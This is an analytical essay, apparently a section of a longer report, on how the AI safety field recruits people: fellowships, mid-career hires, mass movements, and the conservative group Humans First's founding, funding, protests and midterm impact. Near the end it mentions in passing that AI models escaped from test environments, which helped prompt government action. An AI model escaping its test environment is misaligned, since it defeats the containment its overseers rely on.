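The calculation also leaves out the people whom a course puts off. BlueDot has reached about 6,000 people who don't have full-time jobs in the field. If 1% of them would have joined but for a bad first impression, the field lost 60 careers. 80,000 Hours thinks this is rare, but concedes that it is hard to survey people who never got involved. It adds that the most capable people may be the easiest to discourage, because they have good alternatives.

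A popular programme could replace the guess with a measurement. If 600 applicants were about equally good and there were 300 places, the organisers could choose by lottery and check two years later how many people in each group worked in AI safety. Some of those who missed out would join another programme, so the result would show the effect of one course rather than of training in general, but it would still be better evidence than anything the field has now.

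Bergal's team gave away over $150 million in 2025. It has 11 staff, a third of Coefficient Giving's grantmakers on AI. If the field adds 1,000 jobs in a year and the grants are responsible for all of them, each new worker costs about $150,000. If the grants are responsible for only a tenth, each costs about $1.5 million, enough to pay an experienced manager for several years. Some of the money also paid for offices and events for people already in the field, so neither figure measures the cost of recruitment alone.

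In 2021 Bergal thought that grants for field-building did several times as much good as grants for technical research, and maybe ten times as much. The gap now seems smaller to Bergal because there are better technical projects to fund. Even so, Bergal thinks many of the people now joining organisations such as Apollo Research, METR and AISI could do more good by starting or helping to lead a field-building organisation. This advice must have a limit, because some recruits have to do the safety work itself.

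### Researchers and everyone else

Kairos and Constellation estimate that there are about 2,000 research fellows and about 300 other fellows in 2026, so about 87% of fellows are training for research. Only about 55% of the people in McAleese's 2025 count did technical research. The categories don't match exactly, because some research fellows study policy, but the share of people doing research still seems much higher in the training programmes than in the field's jobs.

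Chris Clay argued in 2025 that the talent pipeline was over-optimised for researchers. Clay had discussed the subject with about two dozen people in and around the field, and they broadly agreed that research was not the field's most neglected career. Yet almost all the entry programmes were for researchers.

This can harm the rest of the field in ways that are easy to miss. An exceptional researcher is unlikely to be equally exceptional at running events or negotiating with a ministry. But a research fellow who applies for an operations job can easily show commitment to AI safety, while a much better operations manager from a hospital may have no way to show it. Students may also conclude from the programmes on offer that research is the only work that matters.

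80,000 Hours gives two examples of the shortage. IAPS received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it. Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship trains people to build university AI safety groups. Many participants had the right experience for field-building, but most have so far gone on to research jobs.

The 2,000 to 300 split may still be less lopsided than it looks. Accountants and lawyers are already trained, and may need a reading list and an introduction more than a three-month fellowship. Adding 2,000 operations fellows also wouldn't help much if employers kept rejecting the experienced generalists who already apply. And some research fellows later become good research managers, a job in which research experience helps.

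It therefore makes sense to create training for particular jobs that the field can't fill, instead of expanding every kind of non-research fellowship. The Tarbell Fellowship, for example, teaches writers the basics of AI journalism and helps pay for their work in professional newsrooms. Its fellows don't compete for the few communications jobs at AI safety organisations, and their readers include people who would never look at a safety organisation's website.

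### Students or mid-career professionals?

Some field-builders want to recruit people who are already good at a job the field needs. A professional with 15 years' experience is unlikely to give up a salary for a three-month fellowship with nothing certain afterwards. One proposal for reducing that risk is to invite people with strong track records to a short workshop, then help them with a grant and introductions.

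The workshop in this plan would cover several subjects briefly. Someone who finds alignment theory dull, and would leave a programme devoted to it, may still be alarmed that AI could help a terrorist make smallpox. The workshop would also leave out the field's internal disputes, which people can learn about later if they stay. One sceptic replied that most people need help to get beyond a shallow grasp of an unfamiliar way of thinking. A shallow grasp is less of a problem for a finance director than for someone who will decide which research to fund.

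Field-builders also have good reason to keep recruiting students. Bergal considers university groups and workshops for young people "extremely neglected" relative to their past results. They are cheap, and in Bergal's experience an event doesn't have to be outstanding to make someone seriously consider changing careers. Students also have fewer commitments and more working years ahead of them. But the evidence comes mostly from people who entered before 2023, when there were few other ways into the field. Hardly anyone tried spending the same money on professionals, so the evidence can't show how well that would have worked.

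Whether to recruit students or professionals depends partly on how much time is left to influence AI. Suppose a first-year student needs four years to become useful and a professional needs six months. If the critical period is the next five years, the student contributes one year of work and the professional contributes four and a half. If it is the next 20 years, the student contributes 16 and the professional 19.5. If a professional also costs five times as much to recruit, then recruiting students yields about as much work per dollar over five years and about four times as much over 20.

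Experienced hires and juniors would usually do different work, which this comparison leaves out. 80,000 Hours reports that the field has many people early in their careers and few seasoned managers, so researchers end up managing because nobody else can. An experienced manager who takes over that job gives a researcher more time for research and makes room for more juniors. For the next few hires, at least, this seems a better reason to favour experienced people than any difference in years of work.

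### A few experts or a mass movement?

A popular movement needs a few organisers and many supporters. Supporters vote, call legislators and go to meetings, but most will never take a job in AI safety. Recruiting them is therefore different from filling jobs, and people disagree about it more than any other part of the field's growth.

Alex McCoy argued for a broad movement while leading the left-wing side of the campaign group Humans First. In Transformer, McCoy described worries about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres as "symptoms" of an underlying problem, which is billionaires who answer to nobody. On this view, campaigners who talk about jobs are still addressing extinction, because the same few people control both risks.

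John Sherman, who came to AI safety from television, wants to recruit an "army of surrogates", ordinary people who would talk about AI in their own communities. He also wants to make unsafe AI bad for business. This gives a bigger role to customers, workers and investors, who have some power over a company even when Congress does nothing.

Akshyae Singh started the Frame Fellowship for video makers because he thought experts were making a simple danger hard to understand. One former fellow, Michaël Trazzi, organised the street protest in San Francisco at which MIRI's president spoke. One popular video maker can reach more people than a university group ever will. But views are a poor measure of success, so the programme would need to find out how many viewers did something afterwards, such as contact a legislator or take a course.

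Like MIRI, the Future of Life Institute is an established organisation that has turned to the public. In March 2026 it announced an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that public figures including Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders had endorsed a shared declaration on AI, along with labour unions and a conservative think tank. It added that these new allies don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears.

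The EA Forum post *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?* argues that a populist movement is coming whatever AI safety people do, so they should help shape it. This is partly persuasive, but a field with a few thousand workers may have very little influence over a movement of millions.

Anton Leicht argues against a mass movement partly because he worries that extinction risk will drop out of whatever laws it wins, and partly because it could damage the credibility of AI safety researchers. Legislators listen to these researchers because the researchers seem to know what they are talking about. If the best-known voice for AI safety becomes a campaigner who gets the facts wrong, officials may start to discount the researchers too. Leicht told Transformer that there is a "huge epistemic gap" between insiders and everyone else, and that he has no solution to it.

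Private influence can also damage credibility. Richard Ngo, a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, argued that the field had put too much effort into fundraising and back-room deals. Outsiders can't easily tell whether someone wants power to prevent a disaster or for its own sake. This problem has already arisen in the American dispute over donor-funded fellows.

Violence is another risk. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of the campaign group PauseAI, which condemned the attack unequivocally. Transformer argues that organised campaigning gives angry people an alternative to violence, and that decades of climate activism have led to few attacks on oil executives. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because climate campaigners don't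 usually say that one company could kill everyone within a few years.

Spending on the November 2026 midterm elections complicates McCoy's claim that AI safety can never match the industry's money. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI Factions* that AI-focused political committees on the safety and populist side spent $44.4 million, while those that wanted lighter regulation spent $27.9 million. However, Anthropic gave $40 million to the non-profit behind the main safety network. A movement that relies on one AI company to outspend the others still depends on the industry, and voters could reasonably ask what Anthropic wants in return.

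### How Humans First began

Humans First is the most ambitious attempt so far to take AI safety to American conservatives, who looked like promising recruits. In one poll often cited by Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First, 77% of Republicans wanted guardrails on AI, compared with 82% of Democrats.

The fullest account of its origins is Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. Joe Allen, a writer and editor on Bannon's programme War Room, opposed the idea that technology should transcend human nature. He didn't believe that AI would destroy humanity, but thought warnings that it would could inspire a social movement. In 2025 he began discussing such a movement with Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. Zhang and a colleague legally set up the organisation in January 2026, and the centre lent it money.

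Humans First launched in March as a non-partisan group, with McCoy leading its left wing and Kremer leading its right wing. Kremer was an early Tea Party organiser who helped get the permit for the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, though she took no part in the attack. Brendan Steinhauser, another former Tea Party organiser, recommended her after staff at the centre asked him for suggestions.

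The two wings stayed together for about a month. In April Humans First became a purely conservative group with Kremer as chair. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that left and right worked too differently (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026). In Transformer's view, criticism of the group's ties to effective altruism also played a significant part in the split. Allen left the group because of it, and McCoy did so after helping to make the left wing a separate organisation.

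The partnership therefore failed almost at once as a bridge between the parties. Left and right can still campaign together on AI, as local opponents of data centres were already doing, but the failure suggests that people who agree about AI may not want to belong to the same organisation. Humans in Control, which Vael Gates founded in January 2026, is still trying the cross-party approach. It hopes to make AI safeguards a real issue in the 2028 election and ultimately to secure an international agreement not to build AI that people can't control.

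### Who paid for it?

Critics call Humans First astroturf. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* describes it as a fake grassroots movement that effective altruists built to infiltrate the right. Jordan Schachtel, who writes The Dossier, also advises a group called Innovation Council Action. People who want light regulation have spread the accusation.

Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024, and the centre later lent money to Humans First. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that Dustin Moskovitz had not given the centre money for several years. She also said that Humans First was already separate when she joined and had taken nothing from him. By August she said Humans First had not repaid the loan, and she declined to say how large the loan was. Humans First didn't tell Transformer whether it had other funders.

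The critics are right that Humans First began inside an organisation with EA funding, and some press reports mislead readers about how it started by calling Kremer its founder or co-founder. But the critics go too far in calling it fake. Kremer has organised conservatives for 17 years and clearly runs her own campaign, and many of the people at its protests had been fighting data centres before they heard of her. Humans First could answer much of the criticism by publishing the size of the loan and a list of its main donors.

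### What Humans First did

The group began with town halls and appearances on friendly media. According to Spitfire News, its first tour visited four cities in Florida in a week, and Allen promoted it on War Room. In April, Kremer (2026) wrote in The Washington Times that change "almost always starts with the people" and that the conservative movement was not for sale to "Big AI billionaires".

On 18 May more than 60 of President Trump's allies, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter asking him to test and approve the most powerful models before their release, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026). This is close to what many AI safety researchers want. The signatories argued for it on grounds of American strength and security, and objected to "unelected elites" experimenting on the public, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative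 group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*.

The group then turned to data centres. In June Kremer announced a national day of protest "in the spirit of the Tea Party" in a statement to Axios (*Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers*, 2026). She objected both to the buildings and to the "dangerous AI systems" inside them. A bus tour followed in September. In *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers*, Talcott (2026) expected the tour to cause trouble for Republican candidates in close races, because Trump supported the building programme. Kremer herself sits on the Republican National Committee. The bus was in Lincoln, Illinois, by late September (Raju, 2026, *Data Center Revolt bus tour stops in Lincoln*).

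Humans First's campaign page, *Big Tech is building in your backyard. You weren't asked*, calls the group "pro-innovation" and rejects a national moratorium on data centres. The group wants communities to have more information and a fair deal. The page lists seven risks of AI, starting with mass surveillance and job loss and ending with existential risk.

Leicht would have predicted that order. It may also be good campaigning, since most people worry more about the other six. Its success depends on whether supporters who join because of water or electricity go on to back rules for dangerous models. Gold (2026) reports in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* that Humans First published an "America First AI Policy" in October that included both measures. Many people in AI safety support export controls, but visa restrictions could make it harder for American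 organisations to hire foreign safety researchers, depending on whom they covered. Allies bring their own demands, and some of these may hurt the field.

### What it has achieved

Humans First coordinated 142 protests in 42 states on 18 July, as Reuters' *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026) reported. That is an impressive spread for a group which had launched four months earlier, but some of the protests were tiny:

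| Place | People |
|---|---|
| Atlanta, Georgia | about 12 |
| Tyler, Texas | about 12 |
| Charles Town, West Virginia | 12–15 |
| Kenilworth, New Jersey | more than 30 |
| Imperial County, California | about 50 |

If these five were typical, about 3,400 people took part nationwide, but they may not be, and Humans First had no national count. Its spokesman said the group was "thrilled", while some local organisers told Reuters that fewer people came than they had expected.

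It is unclear how many of the protesters were conservatives whom Humans First had recruited. In Kenilworth, Transformer met Democrats, Republicans and people who disliked both parties, and few knew much about the group beyond its name. The local organiser learned that day that Kremer had helped to organise the January 6 rally. Some progressives had written to her beforehand with worries about the group's politics. The Lexington Institute's *On the Ground at the “National” Day of Protests Against Data Centers*, a sceptical account of the Charles Town protest, describes a crowd almost entirely of senior citizens and finds no evidence of conservatism.

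Few people can accuse Kremer of disloyalty to Trump, so she can criticise his AI policy more safely than a Berkeley researcher could. Her past is therefore the reason to choose her, but it is also the main drawback, because it puts off many progressives and some pro-business conservatives. An organisation that wants to reach one group may have to accept that its best messenger will repel others, which is easier if other organisations are recruiting those people.

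The letter on testing had no obvious effect. The administration has since become more willing to intervene, for example by putting export controls on models it considers dangerous. But before the letter appeared, several large AI companies had already agreed to give the government early access to their models, and incidents such as models escaping from test environments gave officials other reasons to act.

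The midterms went better for opponents of data centres than for conservative AI safety. Gage reports that voters in ten states went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. But most of the Republicans the Anthropic-funded network supported lost, including candidates in Texas, Alabama and Florida, while the Democrats it supported won. All ten candidates that two populist committees opposed also lost, but most were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that the effects of the money are hard to separate from those of the Democratic wave.

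In *The pro-human movement is winning* (2026), Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute treats the Senate results as a victory. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) are more careful in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*. They cite a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but add that more people named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. This caution is to Hendrycks's credit, since he helped to start Humans First.

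Blocking data centres locally may do little for safety, because a company that can't build in one county may build in the next and train an equally dangerous model there. If enough communities refused, training might slow down, but Humans First opposes a national halt. So far the group has shown that it can organise people who are already angry, but it has published no evidence that it has changed conservatives' views on catastrophic risk or a Republican legislator's vote.

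### Comparing the strategies

| Strategy | What it needs | How it could fail | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train young researchers | Mentors, stipends and jobs to go to | Fellows find no work, or become useful too late | Fellows do more good safety research than similar applicants who missed out |
| Recruit experienced professionals | Grants in place of a salary, and employers willing to hire strangers | People give up a career and find no post | Empty posts fill, and teams can supervise more juniors |
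| Influence policy through experts | Technical credibility and access to officials | A change of government ends the access, or secrecy destroys trust | Officials adopt and enforce rules for dangerous models |
| Build a broad movement | Organisers, steady money and a message about everyday worries | Allies get what they want and leave | Legislators back rules on loss of control because voters insist |
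| Campaign within one party | A messenger the party trusts | The group looks like a front, or repels everyone else | That party's legislators change their votes |

These strategies mostly need different people, so the field can pursue several at once. But they can damage one another if a single organisation pursues them all. A group that tests models needs officials to trust its results, and officials may trust those results less if the group also publicly supports protests. Separate organisations reduce this risk, as long as they disclose any money they share.

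Donors have to choose between these strategies because they compete for the same money. The $8 million that the Future of Life Institute planned to spend on advertising would pay about 400 MATS fellows for 12 weeks each, or 50 experienced managers for a year at $160,000 each. At present, hiring managers looks like the best of these three uses. The field already has more research fellows than obvious jobs for them, and 50 managers who could each supervise four people would make room for 200 juniors, if someone paid the juniors' salaries.

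The advertisements might still be worth more than either, since a single good law could matter more than 50 managers. The Future of Life Institute could get some idea of whether the advertisements worked by asking voters in the five states, and in five similar states where it didn't advertise, whether they would support a candidate who wanted mandatory safety tests.
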